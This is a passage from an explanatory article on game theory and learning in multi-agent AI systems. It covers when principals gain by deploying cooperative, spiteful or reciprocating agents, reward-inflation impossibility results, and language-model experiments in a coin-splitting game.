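More capable agents would not necessarily do better. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Oesterheld describes the central case as two companies or governments that each build their own system. He points out that if training mostly makes an agent good at responding to its environment, the agent can be extremely competent and still end up in a bad equilibrium, because everyone in such an equilibrium is already responding perfectly.

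### When caring about the other agent pays

The Stag Hunt is the main example of a game in which a selfish principal gains by deploying an agent that cares about its partner. Consider a version in which foraging is more attractive than in the earlier one:

| | Other hunts | Other forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Forage** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose an agent believes its partner will hunt with probability p. An own-reward agent expects 4p from hunting and 3 from foraging, so it hunts only if p is above 0.75. A summed-reward agent expects 8p + 3(1 − p) from hunting and 3p + 6(1 − p) from foraging, so it hunts only if p is above 0.375, which is half the own-reward threshold, as in the earlier version.

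The lower threshold can help the agent's principal because the partner is learning too. Suppose both agents start 65% confident that the other will hunt, and after each round move their estimate one fifth of the way towards what they saw. Two own-reward agents forage, see each other forage, and become less confident, so they keep foraging forever and get 3 a round.

If a summed-reward agent replaces one of them, it hunts in the first round and gets 0, while its partner forages. Its confidence falls to 52%, but its partner's rises to 72%. The same happens in the second round, which leaves the summed-reward agent at about 42% and its partner at about 78%. Both are above their thresholds, so both hunt from the third round on. The summed-reward agent's principal loses 3 in each of the first two rounds and gains 1 in every later round, so it is ahead from the ninth round on.

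The outcome was close. If both agents start at 60% instead, the summed-reward agent stops hunting just as its partner is ready to join in. By the sixth round, both are foraging for good, and the summed-reward agent has hunted alone four times, which reduced its reward by 12.

Peysakhovich and Lerer study this kind of learning in general and prove that giving either agent more concern for its partner widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting together. They also prove that joint hunting becomes the only stable end point if just one agent has enough concern for its partner. In the game above, however, that agent would have to care only about its partner, because an agent that puts any weight on its own reward will still forage if it is certain that its partner will. Equal weights therefore make joint hunting more likely but don't guarantee it.

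Their simulations are mostly consistent with this. When two agents played a simple Stag Hunt, making one of them prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. With five agents in a star-shaped network, where one agent played with each of the others, making the central agent prosocial was often enough. One prosocial agent had little influence when all five played with one another. In a game where each of five agents chose an effort level and the lowest effort determined the group's success, coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial.

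Whether a single prosocial agent helped also depended on what the agents encountered while exploring. In a gridworld called Harvest, an agent can pick a young plant for 1 point or let it mature, in which case both agents get 2 points when either picks it. A single prosocial agent helped because agents that move at random often come across mature plants, and if one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. In another gridworld, a stag chases the nearest agent and injures any agent that meets it alone. A single prosocial agent made little difference there because the agent being chased usually ran into the stag on its own and learned to avoid it.

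The argument also holds only if the partner can learn. If the partner will forage whatever happens, a prosocial agent wastes its time hunting, and Peysakhovich and Lerer say that a selfish agent is better in that case.

### Choosing an agent with different goals

Economists have studied a similar choice, called strategic delegation. In the 1980s, John Vickers, and separately Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, analysed firms whose owners can gain by giving their managers goals other than profit, because of how rivals respond to the manager.

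Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, each chooses how much to sell, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both use own-reward agents, each sells 4 at a price of 4 and makes 16. Joint profit is highest when total output is 6, so a summed-reward agent sells whatever its rival leaves of that 6. An own-reward rival responds by selling more, and the summed-reward agent responds by selling less. They end up with the rival selling all 6 and making 36, the highest possible joint profit, while the owner of the summed-reward agent makes nothing.

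That owner would have done better with a spiteful agent. An agent that maximises its own profit minus its rival's always sells 6 in this market. An own-reward rival then does best by selling 3, so the price is 3 and the spiteful agent makes 18 instead of 16. But the rival's owner can choose a spiteful agent too. If both owners can choose how much weight their agents put on the other's profit, there is an equilibrium in which both choose −1/3 and make 13.5 each, less than they would have made with own-reward agents.

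If firms set prices instead, an owner can profit from an agent that is slightly altruistic. Suppose the firms' products differ slightly, and each firm's sales equal 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Two own-reward agents charge 4 and make 32 each. If one agent instead puts some weight on its rival's profit, it charges more, which leads the own-reward rival to charge more as well. The best weight for the owner is about 0.26, which raises its profit to 32.1. With a weight of 1, which is summed reward, the owner makes only 30.9 and the rival makes 36.7. Two summed-reward agents charge customers 6 and make 36 each, so principals who can choose only between summed reward and their own reward again face a prisoner's dilemma.

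These examples illustrate a more general result. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, show that in almost every game they consider, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goals, some amount of distortion benefits the player. A small departure from the player's best action barely lowers their payoff, because the payoff is flat at its peak. The change in how others respond usually has a larger effect, so a small distortion in the right direction raises the player's payoff overall. That direction may be altruism or spite. The result counts against a familiar argument that competition eliminates firms that don't maximise profit.

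It doesn't give a self-interested principal a reason to choose summed reward in the prisoner's dilemma, though. Heifetz and colleagues assume that players can adjust their actions by small amounts and, for their main results, that each player knows what the others want. An example suggests that the second condition can be relaxed to some extent. But in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a partner that maximises its own reward defects whatever it believes the other agent's goal to be, so adopting summed reward doesn't lead it to cooperate. Even where some concern for others helps the principal, the price example suggests that the amount that helps may be much less than equal weight.

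### How much weight the best outcome needs

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, ask how much players would have to care about the total payoff for an outcome that maximizes it to be stable. In their modified game, each player receives its own payoff plus *a* times the sum of everyone's payoffs. The selfishness level is the smallest *a* (strictly, the infimum) for which an outcome with the highest total is also a Nash equilibrium.

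To find it for a game with one best outcome, look at each way in which a player could gain by leaving that outcome. Divide what the player gains by what the total loses, and take the largest result. In the running prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 and lowers the total from 6 to 4, so the selfishness level is 1/2. The same calculation works for the other games:

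| Game | Gain from leaving the best outcome | Fall in the total | Selfishness level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | none | – | 0 |
| Ten-player common fund | 0.7 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Two-part service | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Two firms choosing quantities | 3d − d² | d² | infinite |

In the last row, each firm starts by selling 3, and one then sells d more. For small d, that firm gains about 3d, while joint profit falls by only d². The ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as d shrinks, so no finite weight on the total removes the incentive to sell slightly more. Apt and Schäfer find that the selfishness level is also infinite for price competition between firms with identical products and for the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource. In games like these, agents that are not fully committed to the total will depart at least slightly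 from the best outcome.

Agents can miss the best outcome even when a game's selfishness level is low. The Stag Hunt has a selfishness level of 0, yet agents that learn from their own reward often end up foraging. In the two-part service, a weight of 1/2 stops an agent from undercutting its partner at the highest quality. But both agents choosing 0 remains an equilibrium at any weight, because an agent that raised its quality alone would lose 2 and leave the total unchanged.

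The selfishness level is also unrelated to how bad the selfish outcome is. Apt and Schäfer prove that a game can combine any positive selfishness level with any ratio of the best total to the total in the best equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma and the two-part service both have a selfishness level of 1/2, although selfish play divides the total by 3 in one and by 4.5 in the other.

### Principals who care about one another

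Real principals may not be purely self-interested, and they could care much less about others than about themselves and still deploy summed-reward agents. In the running prisoner's dilemma example, a principal who values a stranger's dollar at more than a third of its own would choose the summed-reward learner whatever the other principal did. In the ten-player game, a contribution lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.7 and raises the others' combined payoff by 2.7, so it is enough to value others' payoffs at about 26% of one's own.

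People in experiments cooperate in such games more than the standard analysis predicts. Apt and Schäfer note that their formula for the common fund agrees with experimental findings that people are more tempted to free-ride in larger groups and less tempted when contributions are multiplied by a larger factor.

This is a good reason to expect some principals to deploy cooperative agents for people they care about. It is less convincing for rival firms and governments. A volunteer in an experiment spends a small sum of their own money, while a manager who gives profits to a competitor has to explain this to shareholders. How much a principal must value others' payoffs to prefer the joint optimum also depends on the game. When firms compete on quantities, even a principal that values its rival's profit at 90% of its own would prefer to sell a little more than the joint optimum.

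Altruism on one side also doesn't change the other side's incentives. A self-interested principal that meets an altruistic one still earns 4 by deploying an own-reward learner and 3 by deploying a summed-reward learner. Even the altruist may prefer an agent that punishes defection, since that can raise the total. If every principal is altruistic enough, they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because the payoffs in the table no longer describe what they want. That would solve the problem for those principals, but a principal can't assume that the other agent's owner is that altruistic.

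### Principals who think alike

The other reply is that the principals are selfish, but their choices are not independent. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider an AI system that plays the prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of itself. The copy will probably make the same choice as the system. The system prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so it seems that it should cooperate.

This reasoning is sound under evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the outcome and picks the action with the highest expected reward given that evidence. It fails under causal decision theory, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, and defecting earns more whatever the other has done. Philosophers have argued about this conflict since Robert Nozick drew attention to it in 1969.

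Suppose two principals accept the evidential view, and each thinks the other will make the same choice with probability r. Deploying a summed-reward learner is then worth 3r, and deploying an own-reward learner is worth r + 4(1 − r). The summed-reward learner is better if r is above two thirds. The principals would not need to be exact copies, but their choices would have to be considerably more likely to match than two coin tosses, which match half the time.

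Cooperation based on similarity is easier to imagine between programs than between their owners. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that different people may be represented by copies or near-copies of the same program. But the principals still choose which program to use. If two companies license the same agent and it cooperates with its copy, either company can replace it with an agent that defects. Similarity between the agents helps only if the principals still choose similar agents, or if they have no real choice because one supplier decides for all of them. Standard learning methods also may not produce evidential reasoning. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work in which one common kind of Q-learner behaved more like a causal reasoner, although other methods do lead to evidential behaviour.

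The principals' own decision depends on how much one company's choice reveals about the other's. If 95% of companies that deploy own-reward learners meet a rival that has done the same, the average payoff from deploying one is 1.15. A summed-reward learner has a higher average payoff only if at least 39% of the companies that deploy it meet a rival that has deployed it too. The evidential argument could work between companies with the same advisers and the same way of making decisions. But if two competitors both deploy own-reward learners because these earn more, that similarity does not mean that one would have chosen differently if the other had.

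## Can a sum-maximising algorithm be made one that nobody gains by leaving?

Principals abandon summed reward because some other algorithm earns them more. In October 2026, Shah and Marden proved that if players learn only from their own actions and payoffs, no algorithm can reach the highest total reward in every game while giving no principal a reason to switch. The summed-reward agents considered so far were simple, but under this condition even a cleverer algorithm would fail in some games.

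### Learning without seeing anyone else

A learning algorithm is completely uncoupled if it chooses each action using only the player's own past actions and payoffs. The player doesn't see what the others do or earn, and it has no description of the game. Summed-reward learners differ because they receive everyone's rewards as a training signal.

The restriction comes from engineering. In *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, Marden, Young and Pao (2011) wanted to maximise a wind farm's total power. No turbine could observe the others' settings, and engineers did not understand the wakes well enough to calculate the best settings. They found an algorithm that works under these conditions, and Shah and Marden use a version of it as their test case.

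### Content and discontent players

In this algorithm, each player remembers a baseline action, the payoff that goes with it, and a "mood", which is either content or discontent. The moods are just labels for slow and fast search. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a small number ε, also between 0 and 1, determines how rare the rare events are. The rules are:

- A content player repeats its baseline action, except that with probability ε^c it tries a different one. The constant c is at least the number of players, so experiments are very rare.
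- If a content player plays its baseline action and gets its baseline payoff, nothing changes. If the action or the payoff is different, the new pair becomes its baseline. The player then stays content with probability ε^(b(1 − u)), where u is the new payoff, and otherwise becomes discontent.
- A discontent player picks its actions at random. After each one, it becomes content with that action and payoff with the same probability, ε^(b(1 − u)).

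The constant b is at most 1, and equals 1 in the original algorithm. With b = 1 and ε = 0.01, a player has about a 40% chance of settling for a payoff of 0.8, a 10% chance of settling for 0.5 and a 1% chance of settling for 0.

Shah and Marden illustrate their results with this prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| **Defect** | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

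Suppose both players are content with cooperating, and player 1 experiments by defecting. Its payoff rises to 0.8, but player 2's falls to 0, so player 2 almost certainly becomes discontent and starts acting at random. Player 1's payoff then jumps between 0.8 and 0.2, which soon makes player 1 discontent too. Both then act at random until they settle on a pair of actions.

The chance that both accept an outcome they have just played is the product of their individual chances. Multiplying powers of ε adds the exponents, so with b = 1:

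ε^(1 − u₁) × ε^(1 − u₂) = ε^(2 − (u₁ + u₂))

The probability that both players accept an outcome depends only on the sum of their payoffs. With ε = 0.01, it is 1% for mutual cooperation, 0.4% for one-sided defection and 0.06% for mutual defection. Once the players have settled, these outcomes are all about equally hard to leave, because leaving requires a rare experiment. The players therefore spend the most time in the outcome with the highest sum, because it is the easiest to enter, although neither of them calculates a sum.

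This preference grows stronger as ε shrinks. An outcome is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time players spend there does not vanish as ε approaches zero. Marden and colleagues prove that in a large class of games, only outcomes with the highest sum are stochastically stable.

The algorithm achieves the guarantee slowly. For a player to be a hundred times as likely to accept mutual cooperation as one-sided defection, ε has to be 10⁻¹⁰. With c = 2, a content player then experiments about once in 10²⁰ rounds. Kiremitci and Sayin (2026) note in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* that this trade-off between accuracy and speed limits how practical such algorithms are.

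The guarantee also applies only to interdependent games, in which any group of players can change the payoff of someone outside the group by changing its own actions. The prisoner's dilemma is interdependent, but the Stag Hunt isn't, because a player that forages gets the same payoff whatever the other player does.

Without interdependence, one player's discontent may not spread to the others. Marden and colleagues give an example in which the row player's choice affects the column player's payoff but not the reverse. The row player gets 1/2 from its first action and 1/4 from its second, but the second would let the column player earn 3/4, for a total of 1. The players can still end up with a total of 3/4, because the row player takes its 1/2 and nothing the column player does can make it discontent.

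### A player that does not learn

Shah and Marden ask what happens if all players but one follow this algorithm. They start with a player that picks its actions at random, as a faulty turbine might. The others' payoffs keep changing, so they can't stay content, and in the long run every outcome occurs equally often. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average total payoff falls from 1 to 0.75.

In the next example, player 1 always cooperates. Player 2 runs the sum-maximising algorithm and gets 0.5 by cooperating and 0.8 by defecting. Because player 1 doesn't react to either action, player 2 ends up defecting. The algorithm was built to maximise the sum, but here it exploits player 1 and reduces the total from 1 to 0.8.

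The same tendency protects player 2 if player 1 always defects. Player 2 then gets 0 by cooperating and 0.2 by defecting, so it defects, whereas a summed-reward learner would cooperate. Other players' payoffs affect the algorithm's choices only through those players' reactions, so it behaves like an own-reward learner if its partner never reacts.

A player that never changes its action can also prevent the remaining players from doing well together. In a three-player example, player 3 always plays the same action. Player 2 could then get 0.9 if player 1 accepted 0 instead of 0.1. But with player 3's action fixed, player 2 cannot affect player 1's payoff, so player 1 keeps its 0.1 and the two get a total of 0.2 instead of 0.9.

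No other completely uncoupled algorithm can fix this in every game. Suppose we change the example so that player 2 would get 0 instead of 0.9. Player 1 should now keep its 0.1, which it should have given up in the original game. But player 1 sees only its own payoffs, which are the same in both games, so it has to behave the same way in both and makes the wrong choice in one of them.

### A player that counts for more

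These players disrupt the others without necessarily gaining anything. A self-interested player can do better by following the same algorithm with a higher value of b. It then becomes less likely to settle for any given payoff below 1, and the difference is greatest for low payoffs. As a result, the players' joint search ends more often at outcomes that suit that player. Shah and Marden show that if player 1 uses b₁ and the others use b, the long-run outcome maximises a weighted sum in which player 1's payoff counts b₁/b times as much as anyone else's.

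Suppose player 2 uses b = 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma and player 1 uses b = 1, so that player 1's payoff counts double. Mutual cooperation scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, while defection by player 1 alone scores 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The players therefore settle on the second outcome, in which player 1 gets 0.8 and player 2 gets 0. Any weight above 5/3 on player 1's payoff would lead to the same outcome.

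A designer can prevent this by setting b to 1 for everyone, since b can't go any higher. To gain, player 1 then has to switch to a different algorithm, and Shah and Marden construct one. It has the same two moods, but it never experiments while content. Instead, it becomes discontent spontaneously, more often when its payoff is low. With the functions in their example and ε = 0.01, it abandons mutual cooperation about one round in three, but successful exploitation only about once in 840 rounds. Whenever it starts acting at random, it also unsettles player 2, so outcomes with low payoffs for player 1 do not last.

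Shah and Marden prove that in any interdependent game, a single player can use an algorithm of this kind to make its own best outcomes the only stochastically stable ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, that player gets 0.8 at player 2's expense, which it could not do by always defecting.

### Why every such algorithm has this weakness

Perhaps the fault lies in this particular algorithm. Shah and Marden's main theorem rules that out. It says that no completely uncoupled algorithm F has both of these properties:

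- (a) If every player follows F, they reach only highest-sum outcomes in every finite interdependent game.
- (b) In every such game, no player can increase its long-run payoff by switching alone to another completely uncoupled algorithm.

The proof takes any algorithm F with property (a) and shows that it can't have property (b). If two players both use F in the prisoner's dilemma, then by (a) they end up cooperating, because mutual cooperation has the highest sum, and each gets 0.5.

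Now suppose player 1 keeps F but alters its own payoffs before F receives them. It leaves 0 unchanged and replaces 0.2 with 0.01, 0.5 with 0.02, and 0.8 with 0.9. The outcomes stay in the same order, but the gap between player 1's favourite and the others is much larger. This is reward inflation, which means exaggerating how much more one gains from the outcome one prefers.

| Outcome | Player 1's true payoff | Payoff that player 1 gives F | Player 2's payoff | Sum of the last two |
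|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| **Only player 2 defects** | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| **Only player 1 defects** | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| **Both defect** | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.21 |

The two copies of F now receive exactly what they would receive in a different game whose true payoffs were those in the third and fourth columns. That game is also interdependent, because payoffs that differed before the change still differ after it. Property (a) therefore applies, and F leads the players to the outcome with the highest sum in that game, 0.90, in which player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates.

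But the players are really in the original prisoner's dilemma, so player 1 gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. Player 1 gained by switching alone from F to F with altered payoffs, which is also a completely uncoupled algorithm. F therefore does not have property (b). The proof does not depend on moods or on how F works, so no algorithm with property (a) has property (b).

The weakness comes from the goal of maximising the sum. If player 1's payoffs had really been 0.02 for mutual cooperation and 0.9 for defecting alone, the highest total would have required player 2 to cooperate while player 1 defected. An algorithm that reaches the highest sum in every game has to make one player sacrifice whenever another gains more from it. If the algorithm can't check how much a player gains, a player can obtain the same sacrifice by exaggerating its gain.

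Exaggeration carries some risk. If player 1 had replaced 0.8 with 0.7 instead of 0.9, the outcome where only player 2 defects would have had the highest sum, 0.80, and player 1 would have got nothing. Player 1 therefore needs either to know roughly how much the other player could gain, or to report nearly 1 for its favourite outcome and nearly 0 for the rest.

If both principals make the replacements in the table, the sums are 0.04 for mutual cooperation, 0.90 when only one player defects and 0.02 for mutual defection. Maximising the sum then makes one player exploit the other, and if each is the victim half the time, they average 0.4. Two honest principals would each get 0.5. But each principal gains by inflating whatever the other does, getting 0.8 instead of 0.5 against an honest partner and 0.4 instead of 0 against an inflating one. The principals are therefore in another prisoner's dilemma,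 over whether to give their own agents accurate rewards.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that for every completely uncoupled algorithm that maximises the sum, there is some game in which a player gains by leaving the algorithm. This need not happen in every game. If the outcome with the highest sum also gives each player its highest possible reward in the game, nobody has a reason to steer play elsewhere.

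The proof uses one prisoner's dilemma, but the same method works in any prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff. When the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the temptation payoff exceeds the sucker's payoff by less than 1. A player can therefore make its own one-sided defection the outcome with the highest apparent sum by reporting nearly 1 for the temptation payoff and nearly 0 for everything else.

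The theorem also makes a strong assumption about F, that it maximises the sum in every interdependent game without knowing which one it is in. A player that knew the payoffs in Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma could infer from a payoff of 0 that its partner had defected. It could then play tit-for-tat using only its own actions and payoffs, and a partner that cared about the long run would have no reason to defect. The theorem doesn't apply to tit-for-tat because tit-for-tat lacks property (a). It would also retaliate in the game where player 1's gain from defecting really was 0.9, and so miss the highest total there.

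What the players can observe also matters. In *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits*, Boursier and Perchet (2020) obtained a similar result for radio devices that choose among channels of unknown quality, where two devices on the same channel both get nothing. They conclude that when devices see only their own rewards, no algorithm can both approach the highest total reward and prevent a device from gaining by acting selfishly. If a selfish device always occupies the best channel, the others get nothing whenever they try it, just as they would if the channel were dead. An algorithm that learns to avoid dead channels will therefore leave the best one to the selfish device.

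If devices can also see the quality of the channel they are using, and each channel is equally good for every device, Boursier and Perchet's algorithm limits what a selfish device can gain by deviating. Its total gain grows at most with the logarithm of time, so its average gain per round shrinks towards zero. But if a channel can be worth different amounts to different devices, the impossibility result applies again, even when devices observe every collision, because seeing what another device does is not enough to tell how much it values each channel.

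Shah and Marden suggest that robustness may require communication or coordination, since their players can't detect a deviant. But communication would have to do more than pass on what players choose to report. In Kiremitci and Sayin's algorithms, agents try out actions and broadcast a single bit, content or discontent, with "content" more likely when the agent's own payoff is high. Each agent then commits to the action for which everyone most often broadcast "content". An agent that based its broadcasts on an inflated payoff would have the same influence as player 1 in the proof.

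A minimum payoff for each player would block that deviation. *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2025) measures an algorithm against the highest total among outcomes that give each agent more than some minimum. In Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, a minimum of 0.2 for both players rules out every outcome except mutual cooperation, so player 1 cannot get player 2 to accept a payoff of 0 by inflating its reports. But player 1 could still report honestly, wait until player 2 has committed to cooperating, and then defect. To deter this, player 2 would have to keep monitoring player 1 and be ready to punish it.

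### Settling for the best equilibrium

Another approach is to look for the highest total among Nash equilibria instead of the highest total overall. *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2010) gives an algorithm for this, in which each player again uses only its own actions and payoffs. Players are also either content or discontent, but a content player adopts a new action only if it raises that player's own payoff. Outcomes therefore don't last if a player could gain by changing its own action. A player becomes discontent only after two disappointing rounds in a row, so a single experiment by another player isn't enough to make it discontent.

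Pradelski and Young prove that in interdependent games with at least one equilibrium in non-random strategies, the stochastically stable outcomes of their learning rule are the equilibria of this kind with the highest sum of payoffs. In their example, two players earn 40 each if both choose A and 50 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one that chose A gets 30 and the other gets 10. Their rule settles on B, whereas many others settle on A, which is the better choice for a player that thinks the other is equally likely to choose either.

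A principal may still gain by misleading its own agent about its payoffs. Suppose there are two equilibria, one paying 0.5 to each player and the other paying 0.7 to player 1 and 0.2 to player 2. The first has the higher sum, 1.0 against 0.9. If player 1's principal tells its agent that the first equilibrium pays it 0.3 instead of 0.5, the apparent sums become 0.8 and 0.9, and the players settle on the second. Player 2 loses, but its loss is limited because at any equilibrium it is playing a best response to player 1.

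Misreporting can also change which outcomes are equilibria. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study principals who report their payoffs to own-reward learners. When firms compete on quantities, an owner gains by telling its agent that costs are lower than they are, for the same reason that an owner gained from a spiteful agent in such a market. As with spite, both firms earn less if both owners do this than if neither does. In one example, each earns 1/50 instead of 1/36.

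In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a principal with an own-reward learner has no such reason to misreport, because the other agent defects in any case. But mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so an algorithm that looks for the best equilibrium ends up there. In Shah and Marden's version, each agent then gets 0.2, whereas mutual cooperation would give each 0.5. The algorithm removes the incentive to leave by giving up the whole gain from maximising the sum.

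Kiremitci and Sayin give each agent a tolerance, the most it will forgo by not switching to its best action. The agents then look for the highest total among outcomes that everyone tolerates. This is the equilibrium with the highest total if the tolerance is zero, and the highest total of any outcome if it is unlimited.

In Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, raising both agents' tolerance leads from mutual defection to one-sided defection, and only then to mutual cooperation. An agent forgoes 0.2 by cooperating with a defector and 0.3 by cooperating with a cooperator. If both agents have a tolerance of 0.25, they rule out mutual cooperation but accept one-sided defection, which has a higher total than mutual defection. Both need a tolerance of at least 0.3 to reach mutual cooperation. If one principal then lowers its agent's tolerance to zero, the outcome with the highest total that both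 agents still tolerate is for that agent to defect while the other cooperates. That principal gets 0.8 and the other gets nothing.

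## What happens when summed-reward agents meet self-interested ones?

The payoffs in the principals' games have so far been calculated by assuming that agents do exactly what their goals imply. Piche and colleagues tested this assumption with language models. They trained some agents on summed reward and others on their own reward, then had the two kinds play each other.

### Three games for language models

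Each game lasts ten rounds. One is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a temptation payoff of 5 and the other payoffs as in the running example. The prisoner's dilemma is probably in the language models' training data, so the researchers removed its name and called the two actions A and B.

In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in every round. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both request a number of coins at the same time. If the requests total more than ten, each player gets coins in proportion to its request. Both players see the hands and requests at the end of the round, so a player that lied may face retaliation in the next round.

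Split No-Comm has the same rule for dividing items but no messages. The players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls, and both can see what every item is worth to each player.

The agents learned by playing copies of themselves. Piche and colleagues ran groups of games with the same random draws and compared an agent's reward in each game with its average reward in the others. They then made the agent more likely to repeat its choices from games where its reward was above that average.

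Language models trained on their own reward learned to play greedily, much as small networks usually learn mutual defection, even though the language models start with cooperative habits. This happened in all three games for every model family tested (Qwen, Llama and Gemma, in versions with 4 to 8 billion parameters). In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started out more cooperative and lost this in training. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands and then asked for all ten coins.

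### The principals' choice in Trust-and-Split

To compare the two kinds of agent, the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B eight times on each goal, with a different random seed each time, and played 256 games per seed. The average rewards per round can be read as the payoffs of two principals, the row principal's first:

| | Other deploys summed-reward | Other deploys own-reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Deploy summed-reward** | 49.9, 49.9 | 17.5, 50.6 |
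| **Deploy own-reward** | 50.6, 17.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, as the theory predicts, and two self-interested principals would end up with 27.5 each instead of 49.9.

In the running example, a principal gains 1 by switching to an own-reward agent, whichever agent the other principal has deployed. Here, it gains 0.7 by switching against a summed-reward agent and 10 by switching against an own-reward agent. Avoiding exploitation is therefore a much stronger reason to abandon summed reward than exploiting someone else.

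The temptation is small because a greedy partner gains only in rounds where the coins are worth little to it. An ideal cooperator would request all ten coins when it has the winning hand and none when it has the losing hand. A partner that always requests ten would get the same coins as a cooperator when it has the winning hand, worth 10 each to it. When it has the losing hand, it would take five coins worth 1 each to itself and 10 each to the cooperator. Over many rounds, the greedy partner would average 52.5 per round instead of 50, and the cooperator would average 25.

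The summed-reward agents did worse than this ideal cooperator. If the own-reward agents requested everything in every round, as they do against each other, then the summed-reward agents must have received only about 3.4 coins, instead of 5, in the rounds when they had the winning hand. They apparently requested too few, possibly because they had only played copies of themselves and so had never faced a partner that reveals a losing hand but still requests all the coins.

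Once both principals have deployed summed-reward agents, even a principal that values the other's payoff at just over 2% of its own has no reason to switch to an own-reward agent, because switching would lower the other's payoff by 32.4. But if the other has deployed an own-reward agent, a principal would have to value the other's payoff at 43% of its own to prefer summed reward. In the running example, both thresholds are one third.

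A small penalty for deploying an own-reward agent would not help much either. Suppose a principal who did so lost 1 point a round, perhaps because customers left. Both principals deploying summed reward would then be an equilibrium, but each would have to be about 97% sure that the other would do the same before it was worth the risk.

The figure of 0.7 probably understates what an exploiter could gain, because the own-reward agents had never trained against the summed-reward agents. They had trained against copies of themselves that always asked for everything, and lying to such a partner gains nothing. A summed-reward agent asks for few coins when its partner seems to have the winning hand. An agent that could give that impression in every round would average 55 and leave the summed-reward agent with nothing.

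### Adding an agent that reciprocates

Principals can also deploy agents that withdraw cooperation from defectors. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, introduced an opponent-shaping method that pushes an agent to help its partner when the agent's own recent results have been better than expected, and to hurt it when they have been worse. Piche and colleagues adapted this method to language models and tested it against both of the other kinds of agent. The table gives the row agent's average reward, with the standard deviation between seeds:

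| | Against summed-reward | Against own-reward | Against Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Summed-reward** | 49.9 ± 0.1 | 17.5 ± 1.4 | 37.1 ± 9.6 |
| **Own-reward** | 50.6 ± 0.3 | 27.5 ± 0.0 | 30.0 ± 1.4 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 44.9 ± 6.3 | 26.2 ± 1.4 | 41.6 ± 8.5 |

On these averages, there are two learning equilibria, one in which both principals deploy own-reward agents and one in which both deploy Advantage Alignment. Two summed-reward agents have the highest total, but either principal gains 0.7 by switching to an own-reward agent.

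A principal takes little risk by choosing Advantage Alignment over own reward. It loses 1.3 if the other agent is an own-reward agent and gains 11.6 if the other also uses Advantage Alignment. If these are the only two possibilities, Advantage Alignment is the better choice once the other principal is at least 10% likely to deploy it.

Summed reward can still be the best choice when enough other agents punish greed. If 30% of the other principals deploy Advantage Alignment and 70% deploy summed reward, a summed-reward agent averages 46.1, an own-reward agent 44.4 and an Advantage Alignment agent 43.9. The summed-reward agents benefit from the deterrent without having to punish anyone. But if own-reward agents replaced summed-reward agents in more than about 16% of this population, summed reward would no longer be the best choice.

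### How far the training runs differ

The average of 41.6 for a pair of Advantage Alignment agents is misleading because hardly any pairs scored close to it. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5 a round, the other six averaged 46.3, and the gap between the two groups accounts for nearly all of the reported spread. A principal could test its agent before deploying it and discard it if training had failed, so 46.3 may be a better guide to what two successful agents would earn.

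The own-reward pair is stable regardless of the seeds, because an agent whose partner always requests ten coins can get at most half of them, worth 27.5 on average.

The evidence that the Advantage Alignment pair is stable against own reward is also fairly good. The gap of 11.6 is nearly four times its standard error, if the two averages are treated as independent. The gap between Advantage Alignment and summed reward, when each plays an Advantage Alignment agent, is only 4.5, about the same as its standard error, so a summed-reward agent might do just as well against that opponent. If so, principals could drift from Advantage Alignment to summed reward without losing anything, and own-reward agents could then exploit them. Populations of tit-for-tat players are vulnerable to defectors in the same way.

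The failed runs may also partly explain why Advantage Alignment agents earned 44.9 against summed-reward agents, while the summed-reward agents earned 37.1. An agent that has turned greedy would exploit a cooperator.

Piche and colleagues always paired agents by seed, so each Advantage Alignment agent played a copy of itself. Two rival companies would train their agents in separate runs, and one agent might be greedy while the other was not. If a quarter of runs fail and the successful agents cooperate with one another as well as they do with copies, two randomly chosen agents would average about 38, still well above 30.0. But some companies may not be able to train such an agent at all. With the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

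### Cooperators that follow a fixed rule

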